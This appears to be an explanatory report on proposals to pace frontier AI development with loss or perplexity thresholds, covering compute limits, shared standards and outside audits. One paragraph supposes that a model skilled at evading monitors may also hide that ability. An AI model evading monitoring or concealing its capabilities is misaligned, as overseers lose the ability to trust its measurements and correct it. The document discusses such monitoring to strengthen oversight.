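In Kaplan's account, low loss is a sign that a model is at least fairly capable, but high loss doesn't show that it is weak. His figures therefore weaken the case for using perplexity to clear models more than the case for using it to flag them. Developers could stop for review when a model's loss falls below 0.88 or its capability index rises above 145. That rule would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. To evade it, a company would have to disguise both numbers, including the capability index, which its customers want to be high.

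The realistic alternatives have faults too. Computing power is the usual basis for limits, but Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, much less than outsiders had assumed. A limit on operations also doesn't account for better algorithms, which get more from each operation. A METR employee whom thezvi quotes, speaking personally, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone.

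Agreeing on a common standard is valuable in itself. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* reports that supporters argue rivals and regulators can compare and enforce a measurable threshold more easily than a vague promise. Satellite imaging lacks a common standard, and nobody can rank the field's models because each team picks its own tests. But a shared number makes a promise checkable only if someone outside the company can verify it, and Pachocki's proposal does not say who would do this.

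Kaplan supports sharing loss data and would add three measures: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the laboratories. Of the three measures, the ability to evade monitoring is closest to what an overseer needs to know. It is probably also the hardest to measure, since a model that is good at evading monitors may also be good at hiding that ability.

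A company can slow development without an agreed metric. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing concern about AI systems that improve themselves. But the delay did not commit other developers to anything, and no published threshold would have required a rival to do the same.
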